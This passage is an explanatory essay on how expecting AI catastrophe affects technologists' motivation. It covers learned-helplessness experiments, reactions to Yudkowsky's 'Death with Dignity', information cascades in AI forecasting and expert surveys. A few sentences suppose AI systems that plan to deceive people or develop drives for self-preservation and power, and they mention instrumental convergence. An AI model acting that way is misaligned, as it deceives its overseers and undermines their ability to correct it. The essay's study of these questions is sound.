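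Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, set out to find the cause. In their 1967 experiment, one group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first and received the same shocks for the same length of time, but pressing the panel had no effect. A third group received no shocks. Seligman and Maier then moved all the dogs to the box with the hurdle. The dogs that had controlled the shocks learned to escape as well as those that had received none, while the dogs without control mostly failed. Because the first two groups had received the same shocks, the shocks alone couldn't explain the difference.

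Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered and expected this to remain true. They called this *learned helplessness*. They also found that dogs that first learned to control shocks did not become passive after later shocks they couldn't control.

People behaved similarly in an experiment described by Hiroto and Seligman (1975). Some could stop a loud noise by pressing a button and others could not. Later, when everyone could stop the noise, those who had been powerless tended to put up with it. People also became passive if the experimenter's instructions presented the task as a matter of chance. This result is the most relevant to AI because people became passive after hearing a description of their situation. Repeatedly hearing that powerful AI is inevitable might have a similar effect on an engineer, whether or not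 the claim is true.

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote that their original theory, that animals learn to be passive, "got it backwards". Passivity is animals' unlearned response to prolonged distress, and what they learn is that they have control.

The evidence came mostly from experiments in which some rats could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates a group of cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, which increases fear and inhibits escape. If the rat can stop the shock, a circuit in the front of its brain detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that region, rats still stopped the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never been able to stop them. When researchers stimulated the region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally.

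The revised theory explains why the passivity lasts only two or three days, which was hard to understand if the animals had learned a general lesson about the world. The effect of having control lasts longer. Rats that could control shocks when young were still protected as adults, 56 days later. But control didn't protect female rats, which learned to turn the wheel as well as males did while relying on a brain circuit for habits.

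Much of this doesn't apply to forecasts. The rats were in pain, and an engineer reading that AI may kill everyone within ten years usually isn't. These experiments don't show whether years of worry affect the brain as repeated shocks do. A reaction that fades within three days also can't by itself explain why someone gives up for years. Jo links dread of AI catastrophe to threats that are hard to predict, influence or control, but warns that evidence about causes is limited.

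The researchers' definition of control does apply to Marek. An animal has control over an outcome if acting changes the chance of that outcome. A rat can discover whether it has control by turning the wheel a few times and seeing if the shock stops. Marek can't test his influence this way, because transformative AI will arrive only once and he can't compare what happens when he helps with what happens when he doesn't. He has to estimate his influence from arguments, which are easier to doubt than the experience of a shock stopping.

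The 2016 revision also suggests a different way to help people who have given up. Under the original theory, a resigned researcher has learned from experience that effort is useless, perhaps because managers ignored years of warnings. Under the revised theory, long strain could be enough to cause resignation if the researcher has no experience of effort paying off. Work with quick, visible results, such as finding and fixing a flaw in a model's safeguards, might then help more than an argument against pessimism. Applying the theory to AI researchers is a large extrapolation, since the evidence comes from male rats, but some of Greenberg's respondents said that having something to do had largely cured their hopelessness.

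In the rat experiments, stimulating the relevant part of the brain protected even rats that had no control. People might likewise get relief from an activity that makes them feel in control but has no effect on the danger.

### The difference that effort makes

Expectancy theories of motivation turn these ideas into arithmetic. A simple version is:

*motivation = (chance of success with effort − chance of success without it) × value of success − cost of effort*

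The part in brackets is the same comparison that defines control for the rat. It measures how much the likelihood of success changes if someone tries. Their p(doom) doesn't appear in the formula, since it roughly reflects how likely success is overall and not how much trying would change that.

Imagine two engineers who both value avoiding catastrophe at a million points, and who would each lose 50 points' worth of salary and free time by working on safety for a year. One thinks the probability of catastrophe is 90%. She has found a neglected flaw in how companies test their models, and thinks fixing it would lower that probability by 0.01 percentage points. The other puts the probability at 10%. He thinks the companies will probably solve the problem without him, and that his help would lower the probability by only 0.001 percentage points. With these invented numbers, the expected benefit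 of working on safety is 100 points for her and 10 for him, so only she would gain more than she loses.

| | Expects catastrophe at 90% | Expects catastrophe at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding it without effort | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of avoiding it with effort | 10.01% | 90.001% |
| Difference × 1,000,000 points | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of effort | 50 | 50 |
| Motivation | +50 | −40 |

Unlike the optimist, the pessimist has a reason to work, but different assumptions could easily reverse this. If she thought the problem had no solution, her effort would add nothing and her motivation would be −50.

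The reason for someone's pessimism matters more than the percentage. Someone who expects disaster because too few people are working on the problem has a reason to join them, but someone who thinks the problem is impossible does not. Pessimism makes effort futile by itself only when it approaches certainty. If the chance of success with an engineer's help is 10%, her help can account for at most ten percentage points, but that limit hardly matters because no single engineer is likely to contribute anything close to that. If the chance is one in a billion, her help can't improve the odds by more than one in a billion, however good her work is. The dispute over "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's 2022 essay about continuing to work while expecting defeat, is partly about what people do when they believe the odds are that bad.

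In the formula, fear can raise the value of success, because people have more reason to avoid a more frightening outcome. But if effort makes no difference, a larger value still gives a product of zero. Consistent with this, Peters and colleagues found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Fear can also raise the cost. If every day of safety work brings back the dread, a more frightened engineer may do less of that work than a calmer one who agrees about the odds. So fear can paralyse even someone who correctly judges the danger and what effort can achieve.

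The formula only partly describes how real people decide. Hardly anyone can estimate a hundredth of a percentage point or feel how it differs from a thousandth. Someone who gave human survival an enormous value could also use the formula to justify almost any scheme with a tiny chance of helping. People also act for other reasons. Marek might refuse to work on a system because he thinks it is wrong, even though he expects his refusal to change nothing.

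### Nuclear war, climate change and AI

Many people have worried about nuclear war, a threat somewhat comparable to extinction from AI. In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war. Both groups took the threat seriously, but activists tended to believe that citizens could help prevent a war, while survivalists tended to believe they could survive one. This supports the idea that what fearful people do depends on which remedies they think will work. But activism may also have created some of the activists' confidence, since organising a march together could well make people feel more powerful.

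A much larger experiment on climate change avoided that problem by assigning messages at random. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message meant to produce negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by about 12%, more than any other intervention. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching screens of numbers. No intervention increased the number of trees, and the gloomy message reduced it.

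Sharing a post takes seconds, while the number task takes minutes. The result therefore fits the formula if gloom made people care more but also made a dull task feel more pointless. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, and some people may just have been tired or upset by then. The result is still a reason not to judge a frightening message's effect by how widely it is shared. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but that doesn't show that many readers did anything difficult afterwards.

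*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points to a similar gap in the public's response to AI. In a poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 48% wanted development to pause. Yet a march in February that its organisers called the largest ever protest about AI safety drew about 300 people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the march was in London and took place more than six months before the poll. People can also tell a pollster that a risk is moderate without feeling afraid. Some may think protest is useless, and others may care more about food prices.

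Experiments with warnings about AI have mostly measured concern. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to members of the public in the United States and Britain, in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against critics' worry that talk of extinction crowds out other problems, but it doesn't show whether the participants who became more concerned would have given up any time to act.

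Fear of AI can accompany effort when the threat is personal and a remedy is readily available. Wu and He (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students*, surveyed 350 undergraduates, many of whom had reason to worry about jobs and outdated skills. Students who saw a greater threat were more anxious and also more motivated to improve their AI skills. Those with more confidence in their ability were also more motivated, but believing that such learning would help had no clear direct link to motivation. In Bigsby and Albarracín's experiments, by contrast, promising an effective remedy mattered and reassuring people about their abilities didn't. Wu and He surveyed the students only once, so their results can't show whether anxiety caused the motivation. The remedy they studied, learning more about AI, might also protect a career but does nothing to prevent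 a catastrophe.

None of these studies tested technologists. Technologists could react more strongly than the public, because some of them can change how a model is trained or refuse to work on it, and a warning that named such an action might give them something effective to do. They could also react less, because they know the weaknesses of the available remedies and have heard the warnings for years. Reactions could also differ among technologists, since Hubinger can direct a safety team after reading a frightening post and a junior programmer cannot.

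## Does expecting catastrophe make AI safety researchers give up?

Expecting catastrophe has discouraged some AI safety researchers and drawn other people into the field. The best-known debate about this began on 1 April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

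### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. MIRI had failed to solve it, and he thought other groups' methods would not work in time. Even if researchers found signs that a model was planning to deceive people, he expected managers to carry on, because the signs would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. Since survival looked out of reach, he suggested trying to help humanity die with more dignity. He considered a world where someone warned their company and was ignored more dignified than one where nobody had looked for the danger.

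Much of the essay is a dialogue with an imaginary questioner, and its tone is bleak and joking. At the end the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky says that of course it is, then advises the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true. A MIRI colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had given estimates of the danger ranging from 66% to 98%.

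Despite the title, Yudkowsky wasn't recommending resignation. When the questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting, he replies, "Don't be ridiculous." He was more worried about self-deception. A researcher whose plan almost certainly won't work may reason that everyone will die if it fails, so she might as well assume it will succeed. She can use the same excuse to ignore the next unpleasant fact, and before long she is planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also feared that desperate people would lie or act unethically for a scheme that wouldn't have worked anyway. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because something turned out to be unexpectedly easy and some people had stayed realistic and trustworthy enough to take advantage of it.

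*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by another LessWrong user, argues that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best chance. They might lie in bed depressed, or spend a large technology salary on short-term pleasures. To avoid this, they could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that there is hope. But beliefs are connected, so a false one tends to distort others. A researcher who convinces herself that her plan will work may also have to believe that the companies will be careful and that there is plenty of time. Yudkowsky proposes that people keep their beliefs and change their goal from making humanity survive to improving its odds.

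### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), so a probability of one in three gives odds of 1 to 2. The log odds are the logarithm of that number:

*log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))*

With a base-2 logarithm, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
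|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1.0 |

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% gains as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky joked that a project which doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit, since the second number is twice the first even though both round to zero.

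Measuring research this way makes sense if humanity survives only when the quality of alignment research passes some threshold, and if uncertainty about the outcome follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Each extra unit of quality then adds the same number of bits, however far away the threshold is. One LessWrong reader gave the example of a very successful project that lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's estimate improves by ten times as many percentage points, but both gains are slightly more than one bit. The two can therefore agree that the project was good while disagreeing about whether it will be enough for humanity to survive.

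This was meant to help people keep working when success looked unlikely. A researcher who asks every evening whether she has made survival likely will get the same answer whether she worked well or badly. If she counts bits instead, she can tell which of two plans is better and take some satisfaction in choosing it.

But counting bits doesn't make a nearly hopeless project more useful. One bit adds a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of success at the top of the table and about 167 times as much in the third row. In the expectancy formula, people have a reason to work if it raises that probability, so log odds can motivate only those who come to care about the bits themselves. Yudkowsky, who proposed counting bits, partly accepted this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steepest, and had burned himself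 out to some degree. Now that he thought the chance was close to zero, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. So pessimism did reduce his effort, although he considered this a sensible use of his energy and not a surrender.

Maximizing log odds can also lead someone to choose the wrong plan. Another reader imagined a choice between a plan with a 0.5% chance of success and a gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better because its overall chance is 0.55%, but its average log odds are the same as those of a 0.32% chance, so someone trying to gain the most bits would turn it down. A commenter in the discussion that followed suggested using ordinary probabilities for long-term decisions, and bits only as a short-term emotional reward.

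### How readers reacted

Some readers found the essay crushing. One said it made them cry, and another said they were going drinking. A third objected that trying to die with dignity felt the same as giving up, and said they would work much harder for a wonderful future than for a respectable defeat.

For others, the essay was a reason to start working on alignment. One reader had been put off by an alignment proposal that seemed unworkable, and concluded from this and from Yudkowsky's essay that nobody knew what to do. The reader wrote that this "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". Another decided that the problem could no longer be left to the experts. Pessimism seems to have motivated these people because they could no longer justify ignoring the problem by assuming that capable specialists had it under control.

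Comments written within days of an essay's publication are poor evidence of what people did later. The reader who went drinking may have returned to work soon afterwards. One new recruit planned to spend four days thinking about alignment and expected it to remain a hobby, because Europe had no organisations that would employ them to do it.

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with much of Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked his slogan. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Ladish borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely and limiting the damage, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as though one of them will come. Ladish pointed out that an internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their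 lives, whereas a player looking for outs is still trying to win. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail, though Ladish didn't know how common this was.

Ladish's critics replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive AI. A person playing to the one out they can think of might therefore ruin several they haven't noticed. Someone convinced that the only hope is to delay AI by any means could do a lot of damage. Another reader pictured a hundred people playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish had warned that anyone without a real out should spend their time looking for one, and that crazy or violent plans are usually bad plans. He was confident only that his version worked better for him and people like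 him.

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked writers of pessimistic posts about AI to give frightened readers something to do. One supporter argued that despair makes people passive, while anger at AI companies might unite them, although it can also cloud judgement and lead to violence. Another person replied that truth should take priority over motivation when the two conflict.

The request that posts include a useful action fits the experiments on fear, in which messages were more effective when they told people that a remedy worked. But as a rule for a research forum, it would force writers who believe that no current plan will work to keep quiet or invent a remedy, and readers would think the experts were more hopeful than they are. It would be better to encourage writers to mention any useful actions they know of, without expecting one in every post.

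Scammell and DivineMango collected many of the responses in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022) and added more a year later. Duncan Sabien, for example, suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best rather than whether the world survived. John Wentworth wrote that some people want the challenge of a problem that seems impossible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave reasons to think that alignment was less hopeless than Yudkowsky believed. These accounts come mostly from people who found a way to carry on. People who tried advice like Sabien's, felt no better and changed careers had little reason to write about it.

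### Does despair feed on itself?

Most worryingly, despair could reinforce itself, according to a comment on *Takeaways from one year of lockdown*, an essay about a shared house that kept to extremely strict COVID-19 precautions long after its residents had reason to relax them. The commenter suggested that, similarly, despair makes some people who work on AI less creative and so worse at solving problems. Their failures then persuade them that the problem is impossible, which deepens their despair. Another commenter had noticed that months of background fear damage thinking and initiative, including in people worried about AI.

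Each step is plausible, but the loop doesn't have to keep making things much worse. Suppose a bad month lowers a researcher's mood by 10 points on some scale, the poor work that follows lowers it by another 5, and each later drop is half the one before. The total loss never exceeds 20 points. Despair grows without limit only if each round does at least as much damage as the one before. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes someone who had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than expected, while coming to terms with a more dangerous world. If that person's mood then improved, something interrupted the loop.

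Discouraging facts could produce the same pattern. If a researcher's best idea fails a fair test, she may well become gloomier and think the problem is harder, and both reactions would be reasonable. A survey that asks people only once how sad and how pessimistic they are cannot distinguish this from the spiral.

A better test would follow several hundred researchers for two or three years. Every month they would report their mood and estimate the chance that alignment can be solved, and every few months they would submit research ideas to judges who didn't know who had written them. If the spiral is real, researchers' moods should fall before their ideas get worse, and their ideas should get worse before they become more pessimistic. The study would also have to compare people who had seen the same news about AI, since a frightening new model could affect everyone's mood and estimates at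 once.

An experiment would be even more convincing. A programme such as Rethink Wellbeing's could use a lottery to offer therapy to researchers with low mood. If those who received it became more creative and came to see alignment as more solvable, without learning anything new about it, their earlier pessimism must have come partly from their mood. If they felt better but kept the same estimates, the last part of the proposed loop would look weak.

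For a rougher check, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that people ask themselves whether they feel hopeless about most things or only about AI safety. Hopelessness about most things suggests that depression came first. If someone has given alignment poor odds for years while feeling fine, a new depression probably has another cause. The same writer says that people who conclude after careful thought that their work is too unlikely to help should stop doing it. The spiral theory can hardly account for people who reach that conclusion by reasoning, because it treats the belief that a problem is impossible as a symptom.

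### What MIRI did next

MIRI's history is evidence against a simple link between pessimism and giving up. In 2020 it reported that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time. It still supported some technical research, but its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most powerful AI. MIRI (2025) described the same strategy a year later.

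Yudkowsky's new hope was a real change of mind. In the 2022 essay he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a halt to large training runs. He later explained that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. He also said that not even trying would have lacked dignity. He was still publishing long essays on the subject in April and May 2026, including one called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

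So MIRI's leaders gave up on one remedy and moved to another. A researcher who drops a failing project for a more promising one isn't resigned, though a colleague who sees only the abandoned project might think she is. But MIRI was built around this danger and has donors and staff who expect it to keep going, so a lone researcher with no second plan may find it much easier to stop.

### Staying sane

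Journalists and readers often asked Yudkowsky how he coped with expecting the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published on 7 December 2025, he described three habits and warned that they would probably help almost nobody else.

He considers going mad in the face of doom a cliché, and as an author he refuses to write himself as such a predictable character. He also tries not to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings, since he cares far more about the world. Finally, he decides to stay sane, which he compares to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture become the action. He avoids rehearsing the idea that he will break down, because he thinks people who expect a breakdown are more likely to have one. He insists that this is making a plan and not lying to himself about the odds. He exempts illnesses that need medication,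 but calls doing crazy things because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn not to.

Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said that similar advice had helped him notice that he could choose to be less melodramatic. Other readers thought the post missed the difficulty. One argued that staying sane also means knowing what to do, and that a person who has lived to leave a mark on the world has no obvious plan if the world won't survive. Another objected to Yudkowsky's contempt for the journalists, since some of them may have been sincerely worried and willing to report his warnings. Dismissing them to stay composed can also mean missing what they have to offer.

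Anxiety doesn't always involve drama, either. One reader had trouble sleeping and didn't know why until his girlfriend pointed out that he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in bed. He stopped and slept well again. A distaste for tragic heroes would not have helped him, because he hadn't seen himself as one.

The people interviewed in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* saw AI as a much worse version of a problem they already had, since they could always have died of cancer or in a car accident. This approach is less demanding than an act of will and may be easier to copy. As with Yudkowsky's habits, the evidence for it is that some people who use it say they are coping.

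### Who joins and who leaves

The AI safety field grew as warnings of catastrophe became louder, which suggests that expecting catastrophe doesn't usually make people give up. A comment on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) contrasted about 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. The commenter found this encouraging because it meant humanity had not yet seriously tried. The 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff is much higher, though it covers whole organisations and not only alignment researchers. Competition for training has also increased, as MATS's falling acceptance rate shows.

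These figures make a general collapse of morale unlikely, but they are weak evidence about pessimists in particular. The AI boom has made safety work better known and, in some jobs, very well paid. Many applicants may think that catastrophe is unlikely and that the work is interesting.

Growth can also hide many departures. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 expect catastrophe. Over three years, 25 of those pessimists despair and leave, 5 of the 50 optimists also leave, and 60 new people arrive. The field has grown to 130, although half of the original pessimists have given up.

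Suppose someone then surveys the original researchers who stayed. If the 25 pessimists are just as motivated as the 45 optimists, the survey would seem to show that expecting catastrophe does no harm. Drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members who lasted is a mistake called survivorship bias. Greenberg's survey has this problem because it went to people still working in the field.

Counting departures wouldn't solve the problem, because people leave for different reasons. Some, like Coxon, leave to raise the alarm. Others leave because they have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, also became more hopeful,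 cutting his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

A study of whether expecting catastrophe makes researchers give up would need to follow individuals and record why they stay or leave. MATS's follow-up of 18 fellows was too small and too brief to answer that question, and the three who were unemployed may still have been looking for alignment work.

Training programmes could do better, because they have the names of everyone they admitted. They could ask each new fellow for a p(doom) and an estimate of how much alignment research can lower it, then contact all of them every year, including those who have left the field. If fellows who started with a p(doom) of 90% left no more often than those who started at 10%, expecting catastrophe is probably not what drives researchers out. If most of those who left had doubted from the start that research could help, that doubt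 would be the likelier cause.

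## Whose judgement about AI do technologists rely on, and why?

Nobody has time to check every argument about AI, so technologists rely on a few well-known forecasters and on the people around them. A researcher may have taken her p(doom), or her doubt that alignment research can help, from someone else. Such deference is often sensible, but when many people copy the same few sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten colleagues who give the same forecast may all have got it from one person.

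### How copying can mislead a group

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how reasonable people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In an *information cascade*, each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had. Eventually it makes sense for everyone to ignore their own evidence and follow the others.

Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether a new training method is dangerous. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, then announces a verdict but not the test result. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a researcher goes with her own test.

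The first researcher has only her own test, so her verdict reveals its result. The second researcher's verdict also reveals his result, because if his test contradicts hers, the evidence is balanced and he goes with his own. Suppose both announce "dangerous" and the third researcher's test comes out "safe". Her result is outnumbered two to one, so she announces "dangerous" as well. She would have done that whatever her test showed, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her verdict. He and every researcher after him are in the same position as she was.

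| First two tests | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone copies the right answer |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | The third researcher starts afresh |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone copies the wrong answer |

A split only delays the outcome, so the chance that the group locks into the wrong answer is:

*0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 15.5%*

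This is still better than the 30% error rate of a researcher who trusts only her own test, so copying is reasonable for each person. But it wastes information the group could use. If 101 researchers published their own test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Cascades are also fragile. If the third researcher had published her "safe" result, a fourth who also found "safe" would have counted two tests on each side and followed his own result.

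Unlike the people in the example, AI researchers argue about their reasons, and they give forecast dates, which convey more than a yes or no. But their evidence also overlaps much more, because they read the same reports.

### Whom forecasters defer to

*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a very advanced level, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) urged people who give such forecasts to say when they are repeating someone else's, or when they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

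Clarke also ran a survey in October 2022, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra had written a long report that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

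The people who analysed the results put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Readers therefore learned less from their agreement than they would have from agreement among three people who had reached their views independently.

The popularity of the answer "myself" is hard to interpret. Respondents decided for themselves how much they had to check a borrowed view before counting it as their own, and some may have wanted to appear independent. One commenter admitted that even opinions that felt like their own were heavily influenced by hearing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five to seven years.

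People can also mistake deference for understanding. When an expert gives technical reasons for a predicted date, a listener who can't assess them may accept the date because an expert gave it, and later remember being convinced by the argument. A commenter on Clarke's post made this point, and Clarke admitted doing this many times. People who defer may also accept assumptions they haven't examined. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76% of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

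The survey is four years old, and its respondents were volunteers from two forums. It didn't measure how much weight they gave each person's judgement. It's good evidence that a handful of people strongly influenced this group, but poor evidence about AI company staff in general.

Some forecasters try to avoid starting a cascade. One, in *Broad Timelines*, usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others. The forecaster's full view, which takes other people's opinions into account, is a little less certain and has a later median date. The two views are hard to separate because even the "independent" one came from talking to a wide range of people.

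### Do incentives favour early dates?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that social pressures were making people expect AGI too soon. People who promise quick results attract money. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, but the prediction proved wrong. Fear of rivals attracts money too. American companies formed a research consortium in response to a 1982 Japanese computing programme that later fell far short of its goals.

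Taylor also thought the field punished its doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided having lunch with him. More recent critics were told to offer a better method or keep their objections out of the press.

Secrecy made all this harder to correct. Taylor described an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, in case they helped someone build it sooner. A respected person had discouraged Taylor from discussing the technical arguments in public on similar grounds. This secrecy may be justified, but it creates the conditions for a cascade, because outsiders learn the conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

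Taylor claimed that unconscious bias had pushed estimates in one direction. Taylor did not accuse most people of lying, and accepted that AGI might arrive within 20 years.

The strongest replies pointed out that there were also incentives to predict late dates. One commenter thought an equally persuasive essay could "prove" a bias towards late dates. Another said late dates were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom remembered earlier funding collapses and worried that hype would discredit the field again, which made "not for decades" the safe answer for them.

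Since then, AI has improved much faster than most people expected. Six years later, one commenter on the essay wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that AI's boosters had been right to call it underrated, whatever their motives. Taylor may still have described the incentives accurately. But if there are also pressures on the other side, a list of pressures on one side isn't enough to tell how far a forecast is from the truth, or even in which direction.

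### Two clusters of experts

Technologists who want to defer to "the experts" also have to decide which ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference; 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study.

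Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that users could always switch off a badly behaved system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they emphasized safety research more.

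Deference could produce this pattern if people adopted a whole set of opinions from their colleagues, but so could ordinary reasoning, because the beliefs support each other. For example, someone who thinks an AI will never want anything has a good reason to trust the off switch. Deference would be a more likely explanation if the clusters also included beliefs with little logical connection to the rest. Field asked whether some AIs might have a welfare that people should care about, and the answers had little correlation with respondents' other beliefs, which is slight evidence against people adopting whole sets of opinions.

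Many respondents didn't know the AI safety community's main ideas. Only 21% said they knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that most goals give a system a reason to seek power and survival, since it can achieve little if someone switches it off. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (In the abstract, Field describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this.)

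Of those who knew the idea, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those who did not. People who knew the idea were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But scepticism could easily be the reason people don't know the research, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work.

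A small experiment in the survey tested this more directly. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. The passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, got the best ratings, but opinions hardly changed after any of the passages, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading may not be enough to correct years of unfamiliarity, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, these experts evidently didn't adopt a famous scientist's view just because they had read it.

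Respondents who worried most about catastrophe knew slightly less about some technical parts of machine learning. A newcomer may therefore have to choose between people who know more about how today's systems work and people who have thought more about how future ones could go wrong.

### An insular community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines the AI safety community's epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group produces ideas and decides which to believe. The forums, careers advice, forecasts and prizes that sustain the community could easily reinforce one another. A student might read on a forum that AGI is five years away, hear it again from a careers adviser, join a fellowship whose mentors assume it, and then enter an essay prize whose judges assume it too. Each step would feel like new confirmation, though they all might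 have got the date from the same report. The paper is descriptive, so it can't establish how often this happens.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper, Roytburg and Miller measured how much researchers collaborate across AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword into safety, ethics or a mixture. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one field. More than 85% of the connections between the two fields came from 5% of the papers.

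Co-authorship is a poor measure of deference, though, because people can write papers mostly within their own specialty, as heart surgeons do, without copying their colleagues' opinions. Roytburg and Miller also classified 51% of the authors in that network as mixed, because their papers contained keywords from both fields. So many researchers knew something of the other field's concerns, even if they rarely worked with its specialists.

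Transformer gives more direct examples. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, and having a job in alignment isn't enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

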